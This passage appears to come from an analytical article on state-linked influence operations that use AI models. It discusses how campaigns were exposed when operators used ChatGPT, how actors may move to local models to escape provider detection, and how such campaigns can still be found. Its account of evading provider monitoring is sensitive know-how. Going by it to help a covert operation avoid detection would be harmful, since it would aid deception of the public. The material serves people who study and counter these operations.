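Driving actors away from hosted models isn't always a success, because using those models can expose a campaign. OpenAI would not have learned that the operation against Sanae Takaichi had gone ahead if a user hadn't asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about it. Huo reported in October that Russian staff who used ChatGPT to update their bosses helped reveal campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If these people had used a local model for their reports, OpenAI wouldn't have seen them, and the campaigns would have lost very little.

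This benefit depends on actors being careless. In August 2025, Olejnik argued that covert operations couldn't safely rely on someone else's servers, and he expected actors who value secrecy to prefer small local models. The June cases show that some actors still accept the risk, but they may be less careful than others. Other actors can also learn from each takedown report what a provider can see. Clint Watts, head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told The Washington Post that Dougan understood this and knew that producing more in-house made detection less likely.

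Campaigns that run local models can still be discovered. Their posts have to appear on websites and social media, where Olejnik suggests looking for personas that behave too consistently to be human. Researchers found CopyCop's sites through shared servers and registration details, and leaked documents exposed GoLaxy. Dougan, who had his own server, let a French television crew film his code.
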